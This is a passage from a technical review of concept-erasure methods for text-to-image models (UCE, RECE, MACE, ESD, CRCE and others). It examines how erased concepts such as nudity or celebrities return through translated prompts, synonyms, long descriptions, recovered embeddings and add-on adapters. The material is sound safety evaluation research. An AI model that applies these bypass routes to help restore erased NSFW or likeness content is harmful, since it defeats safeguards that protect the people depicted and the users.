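Without preserved concepts, this reduces to the overlap $s$ from the previous section. With them, the inverse of $B$ gives less weight to directions that are prominent in the preserved concepts' embeddings. If all embeddings share a large component, "nudity" and "desnudez" may have a high ordinary overlap, but a long preservation list removes most of that similarity from the calculation. The edit then transfers between the two words only to the extent that they share something the preserved words lack.

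English synonyms offer a rough check. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used UCE to erase ten everyday objects, one per model, and prompted each model with the erased word and three synonyms. After "automobile" was erased, a classifier detected an automobile in 4.7% of images prompted with that word and in 37.3% of those prompted with "car", "vehicle" and "motorcar". These rates are 0.05 and 0.49 times the original model's, which happen to be close to the invented scores above. Erasing "cat" worked almost as well on its synonyms, with rates of 2.4% for the word and 2.6% for "feline", "kitty" and "housecat". Overlap evidently varies a great deal from word to word, and it probably does for translations too.

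### Adding translations to the edit set

If the edit misses the translation, the developer can add the translation to the list of words to erase. The developer would encode "Nacktheit", "desnudez" and "nudité", give them all the same anchor as "nudity" and solve once. The extra words add almost nothing to the computing time. Developers already do something similar within English. For example, Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" together.

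Editing both words also affects other concepts. In the illustration, it lowers the unrelated word's score from 0.50 to 0.03, because the edit now acts on the third direction as well. Preserving that word restores most of its score but also raises the translation's score to 0.24. No choice of weights for this one row could give the translation a score of 0 while keeping the English word at 0 and $\mathbf{q}$ at 0.5, because $\mathbf{t}$ is a combination of $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{q}$. Such exact conflicts are less likely in hundreds of dimensions, but near-conflicts become more common as the lists grow.

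Images match their captions less well as the edit set grows. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists at once from a pool of 1,000, preserving the ones they didn't erase. With 100 erased, a standard score for how well images match their captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.1, but with 500 it fell to 21.1. Erasing one concept in twenty languages would take about 20 entries, while erasing thirty concepts would take about 600. Translations of one word probably overlap, though, and so take up fewer independent directions than the same number of artists.

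Solving for all the languages together would probably be better than editing the model one language at a time. When Wu and colleagues used UCE in their sequential test with 100 celebrities, a detector afterwards recognised none of the people they had not erased. They attribute part of this damage to using the same anchor for every edit. Each edit slightly changes the output for prompts that overlap with the anchor, and these changes build up. Translations of one concept would normally share an anchor, so erasing them one after another could cause the same problem.

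A list also covers only the languages and word forms the developer thought of, and German alone has "nackt", "nackte", "nackter" and "nacktes". Some translations are harmless words in English. The German for "poison" is "Gift", and CLIP's tokeniser ignores capitals, so erasing that entry would also affect prompts for birthday presents. A developer could reduce these side effects by first prompting the original model with each translation and leaving out the ones that don't produce the concept.

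### Repeated edits and protected directions

Two extensions of UCE change the edit without adding words to the list. Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE), the method of Gong and colleagues, looks for embeddings that still produce the concept after UCE, and erases those as well. Given an edited model, it solves for the vector $\mathbf{c}'$ whose keys and values in that model come closest to those of "nudity" in the original:

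$$\min_{\mathbf{c}'}\ \sum_{l}\big\|W_l^{\text{new}}\mathbf{c}' - W_l^{\text{old}}\mathbf{c}\big\|^2 + \mu\,\|\mathbf{c}'\|^2,$$

where $l$ runs over all the key and value matrices and $\mu$ is a small constant. This too has an exact solution. When Gong and colleagues fed such a vector to the model after UCE, it generated nude images again, although the word "nudity" produced only landscapes or other unrelated pictures. So UCE had suppressed the concept and not removed it. The formula predicts as much, because $M$ normally has an inverse, and the embedding $M^{-1}\mathbf{c}$ would give the edited model exactly the keys and values that $\mathbf{c}$ gave the original one. It need not correspond to anything a user could type.

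RECE then adds $\mathbf{c}'$ to the edit and repeats the cycle. For nudity, it does this three times, and the whole process takes 3.4 seconds. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

The benefit for translations is less certain. With $\mu = 0$ and a single target, the solution for $\mathbf{c}'$ lies on the line through the English embedding and its anchor. Erasing it strengthens the edit along directions UCE had already changed but adds none from the translation. In practice $\mu$ is above zero, which favours short vectors and moves the solution off that line, towards directions that the matrices still weight heavily. These might include the directions a Spanish word uses. However, Gong and colleagues introduced the $\mu$ term to protect unrelated concepts, and their method doesn't search for foreign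 words.

UCE combines erasing and preserving as two terms in one sum, so its solution is a compromise. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that UCE's preservation error can't reach zero, and the errors add up as the number of targets grows. SPEED instead restricts the edit to the null space of the preserved embeddings, so that it has no effect on any of them. If $\Delta$ is the change to a matrix and $Q$ projects onto that space, the method applies $\Delta Q$, and $\Delta Q\,\mathbf{p}_j = 0$ for every preserved concept.

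The dimension of the null space is the number of entries in an embedding minus the number of linearly independent preserved embeddings. A long list of preserved concepts therefore leaves little room for erasure. Li and colleagues shorten the list by dropping the concepts they estimate the erasure would disturb less than average. They then add slight variations of the remaining concepts, and also hold fixed a few embeddings that recur in every generation, such as the marker that opens each prompt. The method erases 100 concepts in five seconds. In the sequential test by Wu and colleagues, the method kept recognition of the unerased celebrities at 54.4%, while RECE did no better than UCE.

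This protection could work against erasure in translation. If the preserved concepts occupy the direction in which a translation differs from the English word, the edit may leave that direction unchanged. In the illustration, protecting $\mathbf{q}$ exactly leaves the translation at 0.34 even when the translation is in the edit set, compared with 0.24 under UCE's compromise. An English preservation list also may not protect the same concepts in other languages. For example, the edit can change "gato" even if "cat" is preserved, so a multilingual edit set would need a multilingual preservation list.

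### MACE and the surrounding words

The example gave each word one fixed embedding. In a real prompt, each embedding also depends on earlier tokens, so other tokens can carry the concept even if the edit cancels the word itself. Lu and colleagues showed this by replacing the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the marker that closes the prompt. The original model still drew a puppy. This may be one reason UCE sometimes fails even on the exact English word. After UCE erased "airplane", 40% of the images that Lu and colleagues generated from a prompt for a photo of an airplane still showed one.

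MACE, short for mass concept erasure, handles the surrounding words and the target word separately. It has three stages:

1. A closed-form edit changes the keys and values of the surrounding words. It takes a prompt such as "a photo of an airplane" and maps each of the other words to the key or value it would have had if the prompt had said "sky". The objective has the same form as UCE's, with ordinary image captions as the preserved material. The target word itself stays unedited at this stage.
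2. For each concept, the program trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to $W_K$ or $W_V$. The original model generates eight images of the target, and a segmentation program marks the target's area in each. Training then lowers the attention that this area pays to the target's tokens. It takes 50 steps per adapter.
3. A second closed-form calculation merges all the adapters into one set of matrices. It finds the weights that best reproduce each adapter's output for its own concept while leaving the preserved captions as they were.

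The adapters train mostly on late denoising steps. In the early steps, any portrait is still a vague face, so changing those steps to erase Bill Clinton could also affect every other celebrity named Bill.

Most of the erasure comes from the adapters. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, the first stage alone reduced the share of recognisable portraits from 96.5% to 67.8%, while the full method reduced it to 4.3%. With the full method, 84.6% of portraits of the people meant to be kept were still recognisable. A version that simply averaged the adapters instead of using the third stage, and did not emphasise late steps, erased the targets just as thoroughly, but only 32.2% of the portraits of the other people were recognisable.

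MACE also did better than UCE on synonyms. Averaged over the ten objects, its ratio to the original model was 0.13 for synonyms and 0.09 for the erased words, compared with 0.28 and 0.14 for UCE. Lu and colleagues didn't train MACE on any synonyms, so an edit can extend somewhat beyond its word list.

An edit made with English words may transfer only partly to translated prompts. The masks and images are used only during training. The finished model differs from the original only in its key and value matrices, and their effect on a foreign word depends on how much its embedding overlaps with the English embeddings used in the edit. Translation also changes the surrounding words. But the closing marker appears in prompts in every language, and CLIP computes its summary of a caption from that token. If CLIP has learned to connect "Nacktheit" with "nudity" anywhere, the connection is likely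 to be strongest there, so an edit that covers the marker may carry over better than one confined to the word.

### From a leftover score to a picture

A leftover score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the images will show the concept, because a real layer has hundreds of rows like $\mathbf{r}$, and each responds differently to the difference between the translation and the English word. Some features of the concept may vanish while others remain at full strength. This happens in every cross-attention layer, since all of them receive the same transformed embeddings, and the features that remain after one layer become part of the next layer's image input.

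Keys add a further complication because the softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens. A modest change to the key of "Nacktheit" could shift most of that attention to other words, so the token would contribute little even if its value were intact. The change could also leave the token with the largest share.

Guidance works in the other direction. If the denoiser responded in proportion to its input, a score of 0.45 at the usual guidance strength of 7.5 would have the same effect as the unedited English word at a strength of 3.4. But its response isn't proportional. Below some threshold, no outline of a body forms and the leftover has no visible effect. Once an outline has formed, the self-attention layers, which UCE and MACE leave unchanged, can fill in the rest without further help from the text. The formula can roughly predict which of two translations an edit will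 affect more, but finding out whether enough remains to draw the concept requires generating images.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX need a different edit. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, criticise closed-form methods because weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones harm image quality. They instead replace a narrow layer through which text information has to pass between the text encoder and the image network. The replacement is a small network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a limited number of separate features, and they redirect the features that are active for the target's tokens. Whether this covers a translation would depend on whether the foreign word activates the same features, and so on how much the text encoder's representations overlap across languages.

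## What unedited models understand in other languages

The retention ratio is unreliable in languages where the unedited model rarely draws the target concept. Several studies have measured how well unedited models respond to translated prompts, but they mostly tested everyday objects and scenes rather than the celebrities, characters and sexual content that developers want to erase.

### Nouns in seven languages

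In 2023, Saxon and Wang introduced a benchmark named CoCo-CroLa in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*. They chose 193 English nouns for things that a photograph can show, such as "dog", "airplane" and "snow", and translated them by machine into six languages. They then prompted nine image models with "a photograph of" each thing and generated ten images per noun in each language. To score a translated noun, they compared its images with those from the English prompt:

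$$X_c = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(F(I_i^{\ell}),\,F(I_j^{\text{en}})\big).$$

Here $I_i^{\ell}$ is the $i$-th image from the prompt in language $\ell$, $I_j^{\text{en}}$ is the $j$-th image from the English prompt, $n$ is the number of images and $F$ is CLIP's image encoder. The table gives averages over all the nouns, multiplied by 100. AltDiffusion m9 is a version of Stable Diffusion with a multilingual text encoder.

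| | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Indonesian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69 | 46 | 40 | 26 | 34 | 34 | 24 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 34 | 31 | 37 | 29 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 44 | 42 | 42 | 36 |
| AltDiffusion m9 | 64 | 59 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 43 | 38 |

In practice, the scores span a narrower range than 0 to 100. English stays well below 100 because two pictures of a dog are never identical, and even unrelated photographs score above 0 because they have something in common. CogView 2, a Chinese model that Saxon and Wang scored against its own Chinese images, got 62 in Chinese and between 37 and 42 in every other language, so a score of 40 probably meant that the model had failed. If Hebrew's 24 is close to the bottom of the range for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Spanish is about halfway up.

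A model's average for a language doesn't show whether it can draw a particular target concept when prompted in that language. Stable Diffusion 2 drew rabbits from the Spanish word, snow from the Japanese and guitars from the Indonesian, though its averages in these languages are low or middling. In a small check with two longer prompts, such as "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", models that failed on a noun by itself also failed to draw it in the longer prompt. Prompting the original model with only the translated target concept is therefore a quick first step before any test of erasure.

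### Wrong translations

Some of the low scores came from translation mistakes in the test. In *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024), proficient speakers checked the machine translations in three languages and marked 4.7% of the Spanish words, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese as possible errors. Some of these were minor points about formality, but others changed the subject. The Chinese word used for "table" meant a spreadsheet, and the Japanese word used for "rock" meant rock music.

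They then generated images from the original and the corrected words. With AltDiffusion, corrections that brought a word closer to the English meaning also brought the images closer, in all three languages. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, this was true only for Spanish. They explain that correcting a word doesn't help when the model doesn't support the language.

In an erasure test, a wrong translation lowers the target proportion for both the original and the erased model. The retention ratio can't correct for this because neither model received a prompt for the concept. The error distorts the results most in languages the model handles well, where the right word would have produced the concept. If a developer uses the same translation program for the list of words to erase and for the test prompts, both could contain the same wrong word, leaving the right one unerased and untested.

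A word may have more than one correct translation. Saxon and colleagues point out that Japanese has three equally good spellings of "cigarette", and a tokeniser would split each one differently. They also found that the image comparison can miss a translation error. The Japanese word used for "bike" had produced motorcycles instead of bicycles, but correcting the translation hardly changed the score.

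### What appears in place of the concept

A model that fails to recognise a prompt still draws something, and often the same kind of thing each time. DALL-E 2 responded to the Hebrew word for "eye" with desert or Mediterranean landscapes, as Saxon and Wang report. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, studied this pattern in seven image models. They wrote simple prompts for people of 171 cultural identities, such as "a photo of a German person", and had native speakers translate them from English into 13 languages. For each image, with embedding $e$, they calculated

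$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\text{sem}_c,\, e) - \cos(\text{sur}_l,\, e),$$

where $\text{sem}_c$ is the average embedding of all images for identity $c$ and $\text{sur}_l$ is the average for all prompts in language $l$. A negative score means that the image looks more like the typical output for its language than like the person in the prompt. Six of the seven models had negative averages, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL, while AltDiffusion averaged 0.05. With Stable Diffusion, more than 68% of the images from Finnish prompts contained trees.

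This default imagery can distort a test of erasure. When Kandinsky 2.1 was asked in Chinese for just a picture of a person, about a quarter of its images had descriptions that mentioned blood. Holtermann and colleagues found similar images when the same request was made in Japanese, Korean and Arabic. In a test of gore, a detector would count such images towards the original model's target proportion even if the translated word for gore had no effect. Running the detector on unrelated prompts in the same language would reveal the problem.

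Holtermann and colleagues also generated images from intermediate layers of two models' text encoders. The tendency towards language-specific imagery was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones. They suggest that an encoder with too little exposure to a language falls back on surface cues instead of meaning.

### How text encoders differ

OpenAI intended CLIP for English only. AltDiffusion's encoder builds on XLM-R, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages, and its developers matched it to CLIP in a smaller set of languages that includes Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This explains why it leads in Chinese and Japanese in the table above, though it does somewhat worse in English. Newer image models often use T5, a language model trained mainly on C4, a text collection filtered for English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found small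 amounts of other languages in C4.

Using T5 as the text encoder has not eliminated the gap between languages. *PaMuk-Bench* contains 10,200 English prompts, mostly captions of everyday photographs, with translations into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. Fluent speakers corrected or wrote 81% of the translations. For each of the rest, at least three of six machine translations agreed. The scores below come from HPSv2.1, which estimates how people would rate an image for its prompt.

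| | Text encoder | English | Other languages | Other languages after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 26.0 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | 28.1 | 19.5 | 24.0 |
| PixArt-Sigma | T5 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 28.1 |

All three models score about nine points lower outside English, and the two newer ones do worst in Arabic and Hindi. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 prompts per language recovered roughly 80% of the lost points for PixArt-Sigma and about half for the other two models. The prompts describe ordinary scenes that the models could already draw when prompted in English, so the fine-tuning probably taught them more about vocabulary than about how to draw new things.

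The benefit of a multilingual encoder is clearer in image search, which uses a text query to find matching pictures in a collection. *PaMuk-Bench* reports the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a relevant picture always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With the English CLIP encoder, the score fell from 0.471 for English queries to 0.060 for the other languages. With a multilingual XLM-R encoder, it fell only from 0.552 to 0.400.

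A multilingual encoder is probably not enough by itself for image generation. *NeoBabel* (2025) describes an image model for English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian, released with a dataset of 124 million multilingual text-image pairs. The model scored 0.11 and 0.09 higher than leading models on two multilingual benchmarks, although those models also use multilingual language models. This is probably because the part that draws the picture also needs training with prompts in these languages.

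Even encoders built for hundreds of languages handle them unevenly. Han, Moon and colleagues tested two such encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, by matching 1,000 images to captions (*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, 2026). MetaCLIP-2 ranked the right caption first for an average of 78.1% of images in six widely used languages, but only 44.1% in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. SigLIP-2 averaged 63.3% and 21.7%. In Hindi, MetaCLIP-2 scored 49.4% and SigLIP-2 scored 33.6%.

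The weaker matching in five of the languages doesn't seem to come from a component of the embedding that identifies the language and obscures the meaning. When Han and colleagues removed this component by projection, a simple classifier that had identified the language more than 99% of the time fell to chance, but matching in those five languages changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting a "Swahili component" from a prompt's embedding therefore probably wouldn't make an English erasure work on Swahili prompts.

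Han and colleagues had more success when they intervened earlier in the encoder. Both encoders summarise a caption in the internal state of its closing marker. Three blocks before the end of MetaCLIP-2's text encoder, they replaced this state for a Swahili caption with the state from the English caption of the same image, then ran the remaining blocks as usual. Correct matches rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost exactly the English level. The state from an unrelated English caption made matching much worse, so the improvement came from the caption's content and not from its language.

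This repair requires an English caption for every prompt, so Han and colleagues also retrained the first few blocks of each text encoder on translated captions, leaving the image encoder unchanged. The average matching score for the five weaker languages rose from 44.1% to 53.7% in MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 38.8% in SigLIP-2. They did not test image generation, and Stable Diffusion uses every token's embedding, not just a summary. Still, training on text alone let the models match more foreign captions to pictures they could already match in English.

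### Prompt language in current systems

Recent commercial systems respond to more languages. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the prompt language affects the cultural values in images from six systems, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2-dev. Its 960 scenarios don't specify which values the image should show. For example, "A teacher and students communicating in a classroom" could show deference to the teacher or equal standing. Three AI models judged each image, and the researchers used these judgments to score each system between −1 and 1 on each of six values.

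Language made little difference. Switching from English to Chinese changed the scores by a median of 0.07 and reversed none of the 36 combinations of system and value. For Hindi and Thai, tested only on the three commercial systems, the medians were 0.07 and 0.08. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States had a larger effect, raising the score for acceptance of unequal authority by an average of 0.31 with English prompts.

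Lyu and colleagues note that translation drift would be indistinguishable from an effect of language. To limit drift, they instructed a language model to preserve each scenario's details and deliberate omissions and to make no cultural adaptations, but they report no human check of the translations. The measured effects are small, so drift can't have inflated them much, though it could have cancelled out a real difference.

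The result also depends on which systems they included. They left the three open-weight models out of the Hindi and Thai tests because these models followed prompts in those languages less reliably. In a pilot, HiDream-O1 drew a married couple at leisure from English and Chinese prompts but not from Thai or Hindi ones. The commercial systems also process prompts internally before generating an image. If this step translates Hindi into English, the image model never receives the Hindi, so a Hindi test of an erased model inside such a system would only test the model in English.

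### Missing words that look like erasure

Suppose a developer erases nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tests the Hindi word नग्नता. If the encoder can't link the word to anything, the target proportion will be close to zero even before the erasure, so a proportion close to zero afterward doesn't show that the erasure worked. If the detector flags 4 of 1,000 images from the original model and 3 of 1,000 from the erased one, the retention ratio is 0.75, but both counts may be false alarms. A language should be left out of the comparison unless the original model's proportion is clearly higher for the target word than for unrelated words. Moon and colleagues avoided the worst cases by testing five European languages that share an alphabet with English.

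A better encoder could expose retention that was hidden in this way. In the simplified calculation from the section on fine-tuning, concept ablation leaves a translated prompt with $\rho - s$ of the concept, where $\rho$ is the strength of the original model's response and $s$ is the fraction of the English update that carries over. Both are near zero for a word the encoder doesn't recognise. If a better encoder raises $\rho$ to 0.8 but $s$ only to 0.5, then 0.3 of the concept comes through, even though the denoiser is unchanged. If the encoder instead gives the Hindi word the same embedding as "nudity", both rise to 1 and the erasure works exactly as well in Hindi as in English.

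Users can make this kind of change themselves when a model's weights are public. *CTA-Flux* (2025) describes an adapter that feeds non-English embeddings into the attention layers of an English-centred image model and works with versions that users have already modified. An erased model is one such version, so such an adapter might let Chinese prompts produce a concept that they couldn't produce when the developer tested the erasure.

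## Tests with reworded English prompts

When an erased model draws the target concept from a Spanish prompt, it may do so because the prompt lacks the words the developer erased, rather than because the language changed. An English prompt that avoids those words might bring the concept back just as easily. Tests with reworded English prompts measure the effect of wording while keeping the language the same.

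### The Eiffel Tower test

In an early test, the Eiffel Tower experiment described in the section on fine-tuning, erasing five paraphrases of the tower's name reduced its appearances from 79 in 100 images to an average of 38. Gandikota and colleagues took this as a sign that ESD-x responds to the meaning of a phrase and doesn't overfit to its words. They also ran the test in reverse, erasing the main name and prompting with paraphrases, and report similar results without figures. This version is closer to translation, where the developer erases the usual English name and the user types something else.

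Their conclusion is somewhat generous, since about half of the towers remained. Part of the drop may also have little to do with the tower. One of the five paraphrases, "A famous landmark of Paris", also fits the Arc de Triomphe. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, found that the original model produces both monuments when prompted only for "a landmark of Paris". Gandikota and colleagues give no figures for other Paris monuments, so general damage to pictures of Paris could explain some of the missing towers.

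### Descriptions that leave out the name

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested rewording on a much larger scale, with 206 target concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of NSFW content. They compared ESD, UCE, MACE, concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not, which fine-tunes the model to push its attention to the target's tokens toward zero.

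For each object, the researchers had ChatGPT write ten synonyms or nicknames, five short descriptions and five long ones, none of which use the object's name. One long description of a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail and a playful demeanor". To check that the descriptions made sense, the researchers asked four native English speakers to match a sample of 94 descriptions to the right concept from five choices. The speakers chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones.

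The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object.

| | Name | Synonyms | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Concept ablation | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |

MACE almost completely erases an object when the prompt names it, but the object returns in 29.5% of images from long descriptions. The retention ratio rises even more steeply, from 0.01 to 0.38, because the original model produces the object less often from descriptions than from names. Concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not hardly erase the objects even when the prompt names them, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of rewording.

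Synonyms are the closest English equivalent of a translation, because they replace one word with another and add no description. Their retention ratios are 0.30 for ESD, 0.34 for UCE and 0.16 for MACE. Lu and colleagues found similar ratios with their own synonyms, at 0.28 for UCE and 0.13 for MACE. Erasure held up much better when Wei and colleagues attached another word to the name, as in "cutecat", with ratios within 0.02 of those for the plain name. This fits the earlier prediction that "Pikachu" should stay erased inside a Spanish sentence, since unfamiliar text around a name seems to matter less than replacing the name.

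The object detector is a weak point in these results. Wei and colleagues compared its labels with their own on a sample of images and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. It was 0.97 for the original model but only 0.65 to 0.70 for the erased ones. Part of this drop may come from the prompts, since the original model's sample used only explicit prompts and the erased models' samples also included descriptions. The differences between methods are therefore uncertain, though the rise from names to descriptions is large for ESD and MACE.

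The same pattern appears in three of the other four categories. Each entry below gives the retention ratio for the name, then for long descriptions.

| | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.11 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.34 | 0.01 → 0.38 |
| Artists' styles | 0.03 → 0.41 | 0.07 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.63 |
| Logos | 0.23 → 0.68 | 0.15 → 0.73 | 0.24 → 0.66 |
| NSFW content | 0.37 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.88 |

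The figures for objects are the most reliable. From long descriptions, the original model produces a recognisable style in only 10.9% of images and a logo in 15.8%, so a few false alarms could raise those ratios noticeably. For NSFW content, ChatGPT was told to keep the long descriptions "fully safe", and some of the images the detectors flagged may have been harmless.

Celebrities are missing from the table because the original model rarely draws them correctly from descriptions. It draws the right person in 89.7% of images when the prompt gives the name and in 7.5% when it gives a long description. A low target proportion after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the erasure worked, as it is in a language the text encoder can't handle.

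### Choosing descriptions that work

Fuchi and Takagi mostly avoided this problem by selecting their prompts. The language model GPT-4o wrote a prompt that hinted at the target without naming it, and they kept the prompt only if the original model drew the target. If none of up to five attempts worked, they wrote the prompt by hand or took one from an existing collection. They tested eleven erasure methods on 18 concepts.

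Their score compares the original model's image $I$ with the erased model's image $I_C$ for the same prompt:

$$M_2 = \lambda\,\cos\big(F(I),\,F(I_C)\big),$$

where $F$ is an image encoder. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if two separate checks both find the target in the erased model's image, and 1 otherwise. A high score means that the target has gone and the rest of the picture is still similar. A low score can mean either that the target came back or that the whole picture changed, so it isn't a detection rate.

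The eleven methods did worst on styles, scoring between 0.18 and 0.58, compared with 0.43 to 0.69 on characters and logos and 0.48 to 0.75 on celebrities. The method that scored 0.58 also ruins unrelated images, and the next best, Receler, scored 0.42. All the methods scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named the artist, but that score compares captions of the images, not the images themselves, so the gap between the two scores exaggerates the effect of rewording. Style also affects the whole picture, so even a perfect erasure would lower $M_2$. Even so, averages as low as 0.2 probably include many zeros, where the style had come back.

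The test is small, with five images per prompt and four concepts in each category except objects. But it agrees with the "starry night painting" result of Kumari and colleagues. Fuchi and Takagi used a different erasure method and also got Van Gogh's style from a similar prompt.

### Erasing many wordings at once

If one word covers too little, the developer can erase many wordings together. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, extended ESD-x in this way. For each target concept, they had a language model write 15 other expressions for it, such as "puppy" and "guide dog" for "dog", and list 15 neighbouring concepts to keep, such as "wolf" and "cat". The training loss has a term for each list:

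$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon_{\text{target}}(c)\big\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\big\|^2.$$

The first sum trains the model to respond to each alternative expression $c'$ with the same target that ESD computes for the main name $c$. The second keeps the prediction for each neighbour $r$ unchanged. The weights $w$ represent the language model's estimate of how closely each phrase is related to the target concept. Every training step uses a random sample of $M$ expressions and $N$ neighbours.

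Explicit lists were needed because distance in CLIP's embedding space is a poor guide to meaning. In that space, "dog" is closer to "cat" (cosine similarity 0.91) than to "guide dog" (0.85). An update that erases "dog" and affects other prompts according to their embedding overlap could therefore damage images of cats more than it erases guide dogs.

They trained on ten of the expressions and ten of the neighbours, and held back five of each for testing. The table gives results for the held-back phrases, in percent, as judged by a vision-language model.

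| | Objects | Characters | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target still appears** | | | |
| Original model | 91.6 | 30.1 | 17.9 |
| ESD-x | 39.9 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| CRCE | 26.3 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| **Neighbour drawn correctly** | | | |
| Original model | 80.6 | 86.8 | 93.2 |
| ESD-x | 69.9 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| CRCE | 79.6 | 80.3 | 87.0 |

The longer list helped with objects and celebrities but made almost no difference for characters. Neighbouring concepts also survived better than with ESD-x, presumably because the loss protects some of them directly. For objects, the expressions used in training brought the target back in 12.8% of images, about half the rate for the held-back expressions. If translations follow the same pattern, adding German and Spanish words to the list would help less with Polish prompts than with German and Spanish ones.

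The gain for objects is probably smaller than the table suggests. Xue and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $M$ and $N$ and adopted the one that scored best on the same held-back expressions, which was five expressions and three neighbours. The other combinations left the object in 31% to 56% of images, compared with 39.9% for plain ESD-x. They blame the worst results on conflicts between too many phrases. But all four combinations with equal numbers of expressions and neighbours did badly, including one of each, so long lists can't be the whole explanation.

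Erasing a concept with broad expressions can also damage other concepts. "Gotham City antagonist" is a fair description of the Joker, but erasing him with such phrases also distorted images of Batman, whom the model associates with the same city.

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead keep the target's name and vary the text around it, a method they call Diversified Unlearning. For example, they redirect "Barack Obama" to "a man" both on its own and in a prompt about waving. Closed-form methods need a different version, because erasing whole sentences with them would also erase "waving". For these, Pham and colleagues mix a very small amount of related embeddings, such as that of "an actor", into the name's embedding.

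They erased ten celebrities at once, had a vision-language model rate how much the images still resembled them, and converted the ratings to percentages. With the change, the score fell from 11.8 to 5.5 for ESD and from 4.5 to 2.8 for UCE. The score for 15 other celebrities, which should stay high, rose from 31.7 to 46.2 with ESD but fell from 31.4 to 24.4 with UCE. For the video game character Mario, the change helped ESD slightly but made UCE's erasure worse, raising Mario's score from 21.8 to 26.6.

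Varying the context helped less when the prompt left out the name. Pham and colleagues tested this with Mario and a fine-tuning method called AP. On the main set of Mario prompts, varying the context lowered the resemblance score by about a third, from 12.7 to 8.6. On prompts that omitted his name, the score fell by only about a tenth, from 38.1 to 33.8. Results for nudity were more encouraging. On a benchmark where many prompts contain no explicit term, the number of exposed body parts fell from 377 to 212 with ESD, and image quality on ordinary captions didn't suffer.

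Xue and colleagues tested only English, and the experiments that Pham and colleagues describe also use English prompts. A developer could add translations directly to the first list in CRCE, as with a closed-form edit. Diversified Unlearning should be less effective against the German "Nacktheit", because all its training prompts still contain the English word.

### What each kind of test isolates

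A paraphrase changes how a prompt describes a concept but keeps the language the same. The text encoder should have learned every word in it, so if the erased concept returns, the language can't be the cause. But a paraphrase can also add hints about the concept. If a prompt mentions a wagging tail, the denoiser might complete the dog even if the erasure had covered every English word for the animal. Translating "dog" adds no such hints, so it tests only whether the erasure carries over from the English word to the foreign one, provided that the original model had learned the foreign word.

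Paraphrase should be a harder test than translation for characters and celebrities, as long as the original model can generate them from a description. Describing Pikachu as a yellow cartoon mouse removes the name, which a Spanish translation would keep. For nudity and everyday objects, both tests replace the word that the developer erased.

The evidence so far suggests that translation into a major European language is one case of a general sensitivity to wording. In tests of ESD by Wei and colleagues, the retention ratio for NSFW content rose from 0.37 with prompts that named the content to 0.74 with prompts that described it. Moon and colleagues found a ratio of 0.53 in English and 0.49 in translation. The comparison is rough because the prompts and detectors differ, and it leaves out languages in non-Latin scripts. Moon and colleagues also used thousands of different English prompts,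 so their English figure may already include much of the effect of varied wording.

A more direct test would prompt the same erased model with the concept's English name, an English synonym, a translated name and a translated description, and calculate the retention ratio for each. If the translated name brought the concept back no more often than the synonym, translation would add little difficulty beyond that of rewording. If it brought the concept back more often, in a language the original model handles well, erasing more English wordings would probably not be enough.

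## Where the concept remains inside an erased model

A reworded or translated prompt can bring a concept back, but it doesn't show which part of the erased model can still generate it. To find out, researchers have used other tests, such as giving the model half-finished images, inserting signals between its layers and briefly training it further.

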